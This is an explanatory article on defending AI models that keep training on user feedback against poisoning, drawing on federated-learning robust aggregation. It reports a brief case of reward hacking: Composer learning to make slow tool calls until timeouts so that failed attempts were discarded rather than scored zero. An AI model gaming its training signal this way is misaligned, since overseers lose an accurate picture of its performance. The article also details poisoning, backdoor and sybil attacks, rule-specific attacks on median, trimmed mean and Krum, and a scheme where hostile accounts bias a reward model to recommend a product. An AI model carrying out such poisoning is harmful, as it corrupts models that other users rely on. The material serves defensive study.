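# Robust aggregation from federated learning as a defense for AI models that learn from their users

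## Federated learning, poisoning, and models that learn from their users

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central server combines these changes and sends out the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the method with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were motivated by two cases, a keyboard that predicts the next word and a photo app that guesses which pictures the owner will look at again. The best training data for both is what people actually type and photograph, and a company has good reasons not to copy that into its data center. By 2021 the method was in commercial use. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr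 and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

Because the data stays on the devices, the server cannot see the data behind a change and has no direct way to check that a device computed the change correctly. The device may be broken, or its owner may want to damage the model. Researchers have spent about a decade building defenses against such participants. These defenses have become relevant outside federated learning because some AI models now keep training on the behavior and ratings of their own users, whom the provider doesn't know either.

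### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. In each round:

1. The server picks *n* participants, called clients, at random from a much larger pool and sends each of them the current model. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which can be written as a vector θₜ for round *t*.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often making several passes over it, and ends up with slightly different parameters θₖ.
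3. Client *k* returns the difference, Δₖ = θₖ − θₜ. This vector is the client's update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model, scaled by a learning rate η that sets how large a step the server takes:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · (1/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

The next round starts from θₜ₊₁. With η = 1, the new model is the average of the clients' models. (McMahan and colleagues use η for the clients' own learning rate; the server's rate appears in Shejwalkar and colleagues' version of the formula.) The original algorithm also weights each client by the number of training examples it holds, so a heavy user counts for more than a light one. This is sensible when every client is honest, but it gives a dishonest client a second way to influence the average, because the server has only the client's own report of how many examples it holds.

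Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round. Because each client does a lot of training between rounds, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard alternative, in which clients take a single step per round.

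Honest clients differ a great deal. One person's messages are a poor sample of everyone's, and some people type far more than others. McMahan and colleagues treat these differences, or heterogeneity, as a defining feature of federated learning. They also make defense hard, because an update that looks strange may come from an attacker or from an honest client writing in a dialect that few others use. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) puts heterogeneity first among the reasons that malicious updates are difficult to detect.

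### Why one participant can move the average anywhere

The formula in step 4 does not limit the size of an update. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues studied the consequences when many machines train one model together. They proved that no rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, the simplest being the plain average, can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. This term from distributed computing describes a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or through a fault such as a stalled process.

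The proof is one line of algebra. Suppose the attacker is client *n*, knows what the others sent, and wants the average to equal some vector *U*. It sends

Δₙ = n·U − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ₋₁)

The honest updates cancel out of the sum, leaving n·U, so the average is U. For example, suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the fifth wants an average of −10. It sends −54, which makes the sum −50 and the average −10.

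An attacker can succeed with much less than full knowledge of everyone else's updates. Late in training, honest updates roughly cancel one another because the model has stopped improving quickly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this. If the honest sum is close to zero, an attacker who wants the server to adopt a model θ* can send (n/η)·(θ* − θₜ), and the server will adopt a model very close to θ*. Adding more honest clients doesn't fix this, since the attacker just multiplies by a larger *n*.

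The server could defeat the attack by giving the attacker a weight of zero, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, but it would have to know who the attacker is. Their theorem describes the worst case, in which a participant can send any vector. In real systems, the plain average has held up far better than the theorem might suggest, at least with the small shares of hostile clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues think realistic.

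### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training, and an attacker can do it in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies crafted training data, which the ordinary training software turns into an update. The classic case is label flipping. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of images of the digit 1 labeled as 7. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software on the device and can send any vector, as in the attack on the average in the previous section.

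The difference matters because data can produce only certain updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient, which training uses to decide how to change a parameter, is always 0 or 1 with respect to either input. A model poisoner can submit a gradient of 50, which no choice of data could produce.

Model poisoning is harder than data poisoning because the attacker has to break into each device and stay undetected there. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore estimate that an attacker could in practice compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier work on attacks had commonly assumed 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million compromised phones. The low ceilings are judgments drawn from surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not counts of compromised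 devices, and two of the four authors work at Google, which runs such a system. Still, the estimates seem right to within an order of magnitude or so, and the higher figures are hard to defend for a consumer app.

Attacks also differ in what they are for:

- An **untargeted** attack makes the model worse on everything.
- A **targeted** attack makes it fail on a chosen class or group of inputs and leaves the rest alone.
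- A **backdoor** attack plants a behavior that appears only on inputs with some feature the attacker chose.

An untargeted attacker on a model that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object wants to lower its accuracy on all photographs. A targeted attacker might want it to misclassify ten particular photographs. A backdoor attacker might want it to mislabel cars that have stripes in the background, or any picture with a small letter F stamped on it. Liang and colleagues classify backdoors as targeted attacks, whereas *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) lists the three as separate types. Treating backdoors separately is more useful for judging defenses, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

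An untargeted attack that wrecks a model is easy to notice, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker, perhaps a competitor, may be content to lower the model's accuracy by a few percentage points. If a model that would have reached 85% accuracy reaches 78% to 82% instead, the provider may well conclude that this is the best available, because it has never seen the 85% version.

### Sybil accounts and secure aggregation

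Everything so far has assumed that each participant is one person with one device. An attacker can gain more influence by opening many accounts, called sybil accounts, and running them as though they belonged to different people. If a server limits how much each participant can change the model, an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 times the limit. If a server trusts the majority, an attacker with enough accounts can outnumber the other participants.

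Much of the federated learning literature sets aside the problem of fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have adequate protection against sybil attacks, and they argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. This position is fair for phones. They put the price of a physical device at about $25, so 100 phones cost roughly $2,500 before the attacker has broken into any of them. The assumption is much weaker for web services, where an account may require only an email address.

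Secure aggregation also complicates defense, because it protects privacy by hiding individual updates from the server. In common designs for language models, some parameters change only if a particular word occurs in the training data, so the update from one phone can reveal which words its owner typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol under which the server obtains only the sum of the updates.

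The protocol hides each phone's values with random masks that cancel when the server adds the results. Suppose phone A holds 3, phone B holds 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The phones share a random number that the server doesn't have, say 62. A sends 3 + 62 = 65. B sends 5 − 62 = −57, which wraps around to 43. The server can't learn anything about either phone's value from 65 or 43 alone, because any other value could have produced the same number with an equally likely mask. But 65 + 43 = 108, and the last two digits give the true sum, 8. In the full protocol, every pair of phones shares a mask for every parameter, and extra steps recover the sum when up to a third of the phones drop out partway through.

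Federated averaging needs only sums, so it works well with secure aggregation. Most defenses against poisoning fit less well, because taking a median or checking for suspicious updates requires the individual values. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a description of Google's production system, also reports that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limited each securely summed group to a few hundred users. Larger rounds add up the sums of many groups.

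### The same exposure in a deployed model

A provider that retrains a deployed model on data from its users is in a related position. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses people's responses to its coding model as a training signal and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. This is still not the norm. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, called the practice unusual and wrote that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelers' judgments. Where it happens, strangers, some of whom may be hostile, influence the parameters of a model that everyone else uses. Would the defenses built for federated learning protect such a model?

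Some of the differences from federated learning favor the provider. It stores the interactions and does the training itself, so an outsider can poison the data but can't submit an arbitrary update. Because the provider already has these records, it doesn't need secure aggregation and could in principle compute and inspect a per-user update, the update that one user's interactions alone would produce.

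Other differences favor the attacker. In a production federated system, the model running on users' phones is not the one being trained, so an attacker who only feeds in bad data can't tell how the attack is going. For this reason, Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out an adversary who keeps adjusting poisoned data. That reasoning fails when a provider releases each new version to users and trains on their reactions, because the attacker can talk to the model, see what changed, and adjust.

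A fixed example makes defenses easier to compare. Suppose each round draws on 100,000 users and one adversary controls 100 of those accounts, so the attacker fraction, δ, is 0.1%. A round takes five hours, which makes about 34 rounds a week and 1,750 a year. These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual service, though five hours matches the fastest pace that Cursor reports for Composer, its coding model, and 0.1% matches the ceiling for data poisoning above. A 0.1% share can be easier to reach here than in federated learning, where the server draws clients at random and an attacker needs about 0.1% of the whole pool to have 0.1% of a typical round. Users of a deployed model join a round by using it, so unless the provider samples among them, the same 100 accounts can take part in every round.

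In a plain average with equal weights, the adversary's 100 accounts have a thousandth of the total weight. If the honest users' average update is *g* and each of the 100 accounts contributes the same vector *a*, the result is 0.999·g + 0.001·a. To hold the model exactly still, each account would have to contribute −999·g. But honest updates point in many directions, so *g* can be much shorter than a typical honest update. If it is a fiftieth as long, the adversary needs vectors only about 20 times the typical length. Whether any conversation or rating could produce an update that large depends on how the provider turns feedback into training.

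The defenses fall into three families. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with another formula, such as a median, whose output stays close to the honest average even when a minority of the inputs is arbitrary. Limits on influence keep the average but cap what any one participant can add to it, usually by shrinking updates that are too long. Before the server combines the updates, screening discards or discounts those that look anomalous. The boundaries between these families are loose. Wang and colleagues count only two, evaluating updates and changing the aggregation, and observe that systems usually combine them.

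## How user interactions become model updates, and where a defense could be inserted

Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of a model that keeps training on its own users. Jackson and colleagues, writing in March 2026, call the method real-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring each action with a number called the reward, and making high-scoring actions more likely. Coding models like Composer get most of this training on simulated tasks. The live loop takes its rewards from what real programmers do after Composer responds to them. One cycle goes as follows:

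1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, usually within an hour of a suggested edit.
3. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and distills them into rewards.
4. From the rewards, it calculates how to adjust all of the model's parameters, which gives a new checkpoint.
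5. It runs the new checkpoint on evaluation suites to look for significant regressions. One of these suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
6. If the results are good, it ships the new checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

The five-hour pace matters because Cursor wants to train on data produced by the current model or one very close to it. Older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

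Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes. Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. The training loop probably rewards something close to persistent edits and satisfied users, so the results are better evidence that live training can improve the measures it optimizes than that Composer became a better programmer.

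It isn't clear how much of the current Composer comes from live use. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that imitate real sessions. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk given after Composer 2.5 came out in May, describes a slower route. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments and A/B tests help Cursor decide which evaluations and training tasks to build, and Cursor then trains the model on those tasks. An attacker would have much less control over this route because Cursor designs the tasks.

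Other companies also train on live use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took its social chat model through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in July 2024. Meta's cycle takes weeks or months, and paid annotators supply most of the reward. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory sells automatic retraining from live use, and that its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey.

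### From one response to a change in the parameters

How much can one user's response change a model? Jain gives the formula for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day and took 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint in September 2025. Each interaction contributes

R(s, a) · ∇θ log π(a | s, θ)

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. The second factor is a gradient, the vector of parameter changes that would most quickly make *a* more likely. A positive reward moves the model along this vector, and a negative reward moves it the opposite way.

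In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when it expects to do worse than that. (The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and other things.)

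Suppose a toy model has one parameter θ and shows a suggestion with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of log q is 1 − q. Each suggestion shown contributes this gradient multiplied by a weight, which is 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion and −0.25 if the user rejects it. If q is 0.6, an acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.4 = +0.30 and a rejection contributes −0.25 × 0.4 = −0.10. A user who sees ten suggestions and accepts four produces an average update of (4 × 0.30 − 6 × 0.10)/10 = +0.06. A hostile account can produce +0.30 by accepting everything or −0.10 by rejecting everything.

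The provider normally computes only one gradient, over everyone's interactions at once. If account *k* has mₖ of the M interactions in a batch and its own average gradient is Gₖ, the pooled gradient is

G = (m₁/M)·G₁ + (m₂/M)·G₂ + …

This is the same weighting by number of examples that federated averaging uses, so most of the federated vocabulary carries over:

| Federated learning | Live training on users | What changes for a defense |
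|---|---|---|
| Client, such as a phone | Account | Extra accounts may cost almost nothing |
| Local data | Logged conversations, edits and ratings | The provider can read them |
| Update that the client computes | Gradient that the provider computes from one account's logs | Nobody outside can submit a vector |
| Number of examples, as the client reports it | Number of logged interactions | The provider can count them, but a script can generate more |
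| Server's random choice of clients | Whoever uses the product | An attacker can take part every time |
| Plain average | One gradient over the pooled logs | Per-user updates don't exist unless the provider computes them |
| Round | Checkpoint, as often as every five hours | An attacker can try out each new model |

### What helps the provider

Users can't send arbitrary vectors, so no account in the toy model can move the average to any value it chooses. Each interaction contributes between −0.10 and +0.30. The user controls the code or prompt and the response to what the model did, but the model chooses the action. With this kind of reward, an attacker can only strengthen or weaken things the model already does some of the time.

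One gap in this protection is that it limits each interaction rather than each account, so an attacker can make up for small updates by sending many of them. In the running example, the adversary needed updates about 20 times the typical length. If the provider weights accounts by their number of interactions, a script could have roughly the same effect by producing 20 times the usual number of interactions, all pushing the model in the same direction. Fewer would probably be enough, because an honest user's interactions partly cancel one another.

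The other gap appears when training uses what people write as well as whether they approve. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes comparing the model's original response with the one it would have given if it had already seen the user's follow-up message, then training it toward the second. Using this method on real chat logs improved instruction following without degrading other capabilities. But a user who can write the correction has more control over the direction of the update than one who can only rate a response.

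Because the provider keeps the raw data, it can also read the conversation behind a strange update, compare accounts, and recompute an old round without accounts later found to be hostile. These checks require the logs to reach the provider. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) assumes that the server typically can't access the environments in which users run the model. A system built under that assumption would be much closer to ordinary federated learning.

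### Why per-user updates are hard to use

Most users contribute little in any one round, and their contributions are noisy. Jackson and colleagues say their objective needs large batches before they see progress, and one user's interactions make a very small batch. In the running example, the cosine similarity between one user's update and the honest average is only about 0.02, so the two are almost at right angles. A defense that flags updates pointing in an unusual direction would therefore flag nearly all of them.

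Automatic labeling adds more noise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user turn after the first in 108 real conversations, then asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the turns that contained feedback. It found 36% of them, and 61% of the turns it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models would presumably do better, but some messages are ambiguous to any reader.

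Grouping users reduces the noise in each update but contaminates a larger share of the updates. If the provider splits the 100,000 users at random into 1,000 groups of 100 and treats each group as one client, the noise in each update falls by a factor of ten. But about 95 of the groups will contain at least one hostile account, so the share of contaminated inputs rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. The hostile account in such a group usually has only a hundredth of the group's weight, though. Whether grouping helps depends on the aggregation rule and on how large a hostile update can get.

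Computing and storing a separate gradient for each user is another obstacle. The usual training software adds up gradients across a batch as it goes, so keeping them separate requires separate passes or special code. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor updates all of them during reinforcement learning. At two bytes per parameter, one update takes about 2 terabytes, and updates from 100,000 users would take about 200 petabytes. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, so many entries in a light user's update would be zero. That saves some space, but it also makes users' updates harder to compare because they affect different parameters.

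Storage is a serious problem only for some defenses. To cap the length of updates, a provider can compute each one, shrink it if necessary, add it to a running total and discard it. Computing a median requires every user's value for each parameter, although the provider could work through the parameters in pieces or use only a sample of them.

The hardest obstacle is that training often combines data from different users before any gradient is computed. One way is through the baseline, the reference level that determines whether a reward counts as good or bad. On simulated tasks, Cursor runs Composer several times on the same prompt and compares the attempts. This isn't possible in a live conversation because, as *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) points out, a log can't show how the same customer would have reacted to a different reply. A provider is therefore likely to compare each reward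 with rewards from other users.

Suppose four honest users respond, with two acceptances earning a reward of 0.75 each and two rejections earning −0.25 each. The mean is 0.25, and subtracting it makes each acceptance count as +0.50 and each rejection as −0.50. If an attacker adds one more 0.75, the mean rises to 0.35, and the honest responses count as +0.40 and −0.60. The attacker has changed the honest users' updates without altering their data. In a batch of 100,000 equally weighted users, 100 hostile accounts could shift the mean by at most 0.001, which hardly matters. In small groups the effect could matter a lot, especially if the provider also divides by the standard deviation. Cursor avoids that division in its simulated training because it greatly magnifies trivial differences when all the attempts are about equally good.

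Reward models are a more serious problem. A reward model predicts how people would judge a response, and the main model trains on those predictions. Meta trained several on user signals, such as whether a user gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. Suppose 100 hostile accounts give a thumbs-up to every response that recommends a certain product. If the reward model learns this pattern, it will give higher scores to such responses in everyone's conversations. Updates from honest users will then also train the main model to recommend the product, so a defense that discards the gradients from all 100 hostile accounts will remove almost none of the attacker's influence.

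### Three places to put a defense

A provider could apply a defense to ratings, training examples or per-user gradients. The order of these stages matters because a defense can't undo any mixing of users' data that happened before it.

**Ratings** are the easiest place to insert a defense, since each is a single number and still belongs to one account. The provider could limit how many ratings per account reach the reward model, or combine several people's ratings of the same response with a median. In ordinary use, though, only one person sees a given response, so there are usually no other ratings to combine. A provider can pay for repeated ratings instead. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of response pairs. On a test set of unanimous judgments, a reward model trained only on the pairs where all three agreed reached 70.9% accuracy, and one trained on a single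 randomly chosen label per pair reached 71.0%. So reward models can average out honest disagreement quite well. This is weak evidence about an attack, in which the wrong labels would all err in the same direction.

Meta also limits its exposure by giving user signals a minor role. Nie and colleagues found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward comes from annotators' preferences. Meta kept only two user signals, continuing the conversation and thumbs-up, and used them to select training data.

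**Training examples** are the next place for a defense. The provider can drop, cap or down-weight interactions before any heavy computation, and some companies already do so for other reasons. Meta filters its logs for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicate prompts, and lets no single chat character supply more than 3% of the conversations. Removing near-duplicates would stop a crude campaign that pastes the same text from many accounts, though rewording the text might get around it. The cap would need to apply to accounts rather than characters to limit an attacker directly. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) examines whether each user message justifies a lasting change and when that change should apply. Keeping a change within its proper scope would also limit the damage from a malicious message, if the system judged the scope correctly.

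An equal number of examples doesn't mean equal influence, because some conversations produce much larger gradients than others. Dropping examples also changes what the model learns. Feng describes a training run that discarded attempts that ran out of time. On hard problems, the model could avoid a reward of zero by making many slow tool calls until it hit the time limit. Composer learned a similar workaround when Cursor discarded its invalid tool calls. A provider that drops suspicious-looking conversations should check that the model isn't learning to make its failures look suspicious.

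Federated defenses need the fewest changes when applied to **per-user gradients**, because the provider has one vector per participant, as a federated server does. The provider can directly measure and limit how strongly each account pushes the model, which it can't do by counting examples. Apart from the overhead and the noise, the main complication is the optimizer, the procedure that turns the combined gradient into a change in the parameters. Cursor trains Composer 2 with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. A small but steady push on a parameter that honest users rarely affect can therefore produce a step of ordinary size, so capping the length of each user's gradient does not by itself cap how far that user can move the model.

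The right place for a defense depends on how the provider computes rewards. When each reward comes directly from one user's response, as in the simplified version of Tab, each account's influence stays separate in the gradients, apart from any shared baseline, so a defense can work there. When the provider trains a reward model on everyone's ratings, it has to protect the ratings first.

A single attacker also makes up a larger fraction of a smaller user base. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and Trajectory's customers train models for their own specialized work. In a firm with 500 users, one account is 0.2% of the total, twice the attacker fraction in the running example. But such a firm knows who its users are, so fake accounts are much less of a worry than one compromised or disgruntled employee.

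## Replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule

A single client can move the plain average to any value, but not the median. Suppose six honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a parameter, and an attacker sends −20. The mean of the seven numbers is −2.0, so the model moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle number in sorted order, is 1.0. A trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest numbers and averages the other five gives 0.96. Both are close to the honest clients' average of 1.0, and neither would change if the attacker sent −20 million instead.

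### The main rules

Robust aggregation rules extend this idea from single numbers to the long vectors that clients send. Below, x₁, …, xₙ are the updates, and *f* of them are hostile.

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter separately, take the median of the n values. The result may not resemble any client's update. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0).
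- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter separately, drop the β largest and β smallest values and average the remaining n − 2β.
- **Geometric median.** Find the vector v that minimizes ‖x₁ − v‖ + … + ‖xₙ − v‖, the sum of the distances to all the updates. The mean minimizes the sum of *squared* distances, which is why far-off points affect it so much. With plain distances, every update pulls v toward itself with the same force, however far away it is.
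- **Krum.** Give each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors. Use the update with the lowest score and discard all the others. In the example above, with f = 1, each number has four nearest neighbors. The two clients that sent 1.0 score 0.06, and the attacker scores about 1,750. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.
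- **Bulyan.** Run Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until there are n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, average the n − 4f values closest to the median.

Bulyan fixes a weakness in how Krum measures distance. *Cronus*, a 2019 paper on collaborative learning, explains that small differences add up over many parameters. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can therefore change a single parameter by about 10 and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. Bulyan's second step removes this kind of outlier because it examines each parameter separately.

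The rules differ in how many attackers they tolerate and how much work they require. The table draws on *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) and *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020).

| Rule | Attackers it can tolerate | Needs an estimate of f? | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
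| Coordinate-wise median | Under half | No | Grows with n |
| Trimmed mean | Up to β, which must be under n/2 | Yes, to set β | Grows with n, plus sorting |
| Geometric median | Under half | No | Grows with n, repeated over several passes |
| Krum | Just under half (n ≥ 2f + 3) | Yes | Grows with n² |
| Bulyan | Just under a quarter (n ≥ 4f + 3) | Yes | Grows with n², and much slower than Krum |

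All of these limits are far above the 0.1% in the running example. The amount of computation is more of a problem, since with 100,000 users Krum would have to compare about 5 billion pairs of updates. Fang and colleagues left Bulyan out of their main experiments because it doesn't scale even to ordinary federated learning.

A worse problem with Krum in live training is that it moves the model along one user's update. In the running example, a single user's update is almost at right angles to the honest average, so a provider using Krum would take a nearly random step every round, even if all its users were honest.

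It is also hard to choose *f*. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, point out that Krum and Multi-Krum need to know the maximum number of malicious clients in advance. A service where accounts are easy to create has no good way to find this out. If the estimate is too low, the defense can fail. In one experiment in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), Bulyan set for one attacker did about as well as no defense. If the estimate is too high, the server throws away good data. Fang and colleagues found that trimming more values made the trimmed mean somewhat less accurate when there was no attack, so a provider has a constant reason to trim too little.

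### What a robust rule can guarantee

The classical measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the largest attacker fraction at which a rule's error is still bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to ruin a model. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, therefore proposed a stricter definition. Let x̄ be the average of the honest updates, x̂ the rule's output, and ρ² a bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates, so that ρ² measures how much honest participants disagree. The honest updates must be independent of one another. A rule is robust if, for every attacker fraction δ up to some maximum δₘₐₓ,

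E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

where c is a constant. With no attackers, the rule must return the exact honest average. It must also do so when all honest updates are identical. Between these extremes, its error may grow only in proportion to the number of attackers and the amount of disagreement.

Karimireddy and colleagues also show that for any rule, there are cases where the error is at least δρ², and that if δ is above one half, the error can be infinite. This lower bound doesn't depend on the number of participants, n, so adding participants doesn't lower it, although an average normally gets more accurate as the sample grows.

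No aggregation rule can always recover the honest clients' average. Suppose 90% of the updates are 0, 10% are 1, and the server knows that up to 10% of clients may be hostile. The honest average is 0 if attackers sent all the 1s, and 0.1 if every client is honest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its result will be off by at least 0.05 in one of them, however many clients there are.

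In the running example, a typical user's update has length L. Two honest updates are almost at right angles, so ρ² is about 2L². With δ = 0.001, δρ² is 0.002L², so the bound corresponds to an error of about 0.045L. The average of the honest updates is only about 0.02L long. Whatever the aggregation rule, in the worst case 100 hostile accounts could cause an error more than twice as large as everything the model would have learned from the other 99,900 users.

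This worst case requires hostile updates tens of times longer than typical ones, in a population where a few honest updates are also that long. Thumbs-up ratings probably don't produce updates like that. Still, the worst case suggests that a provider would gain more by keeping updates short and reducing their noise than by searching for a better aggregation formula.

The constant c matters too. For centered clipping, a rule that caps how far each update can lie from a reference point, Karimireddy and colleagues proved the guarantee only with c = 4,000, though they didn't try to make c small. With a constant that large, the guarantee is too loose to be useful in the running example.

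### Failures with no attacker

The median, the geometric median and Krum don't meet this definition on their own, because they can be wrong even when δ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues call them "middle-seekers". Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum, Bulyan and the median always return +1 or −1, no matter how many clients there are.

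Replacing the mean with the median would also change what the toy version of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, is trained to do, as well as how well its training resists attack. In that version, an accepted suggestion contributes +0.30 and a rejected one −0.10. Suppose each user sees one suggestion and 30% accept it. The mean is 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.10 = +0.02, so the model learns to show such suggestions slightly more often. The median is −0.10, so the model learns to show them less often. The median raises the acceptance rate at which a suggestion is worth showing from 25% to 50%, and a trimmed mean that drops 5% on each side raises it to 27.5%.

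Skewed data causes a milder version of the problem. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5, but its median is about 1.26, and collecting more data doesn't close the gap. They cite evidence that such heavy-tailed distributions are common in deep learning, particularly in language tasks.

They also tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made each digit half as common as the one before, so that the two most common digits accounted for 75% of the images, and split the images among 16 honest machines. Each machine computed its update from one image at a time. With the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, accuracy stalled at 75% because the models had learned only the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centered clipping avoided this failure.

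One image per update is an extreme setting, and larger batches solve the problem when every machine has similar data, but users of a deployed model don't have similar data. Suppose that 5 out of 100 users report a real problem on a rare subject, such as wrong dosages for an uncommon medicine, and the other 95 never discuss the subject and contribute zero to the relevant parameters. The plain average passes on a twentieth of the correction each round, while the median is zero. A trimmed mean that drops 5% on each side is also zero, because it removes all five reports and five of the zeros. Real updates would contain noise instead of exact zeros, but this hardly changes the result. If the 95 contributions are normally distributed around zero, even five arbitrarily large reports move the median by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

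Trimming less reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. In the running example, a provider that trims just enough to remove the 100 hostile accounts would drop 100 values on each side. If 250 of the 100,000 users reported the dosage problem, 150 reports would survive, and the correction would keep 60% of its strength. If only 90 users reported it, the model would learn nothing from their reports.

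### Attacks designed for a particular rule

An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can send updates that the rule will accept. Fang and colleagues designed such attacks, in which the attacker works out whether the honest updates would raise or lower each parameter, then tries to push it as far as possible the other way.

The attack on the median and the trimmed mean is simple. If a parameter would have gone up, every hostile client sends a value slightly below the smallest honest value. The rule discards some of these low values, but the remaining values are lower on average than they would have been without the attack. An attacker who can't see the honest updates estimates their mean and standard deviation from the devices it controls, then sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

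Attacking Krum requires a different method. One hostile client sends the current model with every parameter shifted by λ in the harmful direction, and the other hostile clients send near-copies. With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbors. The 19 near-copies are almost no distance from the harmful update, so it only needs to be reasonably close to 59 honest ones. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum would choose the harmful update.

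Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives error rates for a simple classifier (logistic regression) on MNIST. In the "flipped labels" column, the hostile clients trained normally on wrongly labeled images. "Partial knowledge" means the attacker saw only its own devices.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Tailored attack, partial knowledge | Tailored attack, full knowledge |
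|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

Krum did worst because when it selects an attacker's update, there are no honest updates to dilute it. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, even though only one of the ten clients was an attacker. Bulyan has the same weakness. *SparseFed* (2021) explains that when honest updates are far apart, a few attackers who send identical updates are at distance zero from one another, so Krum selects at least one of them, and Bulyan's trimming step is unlikely to remove it.

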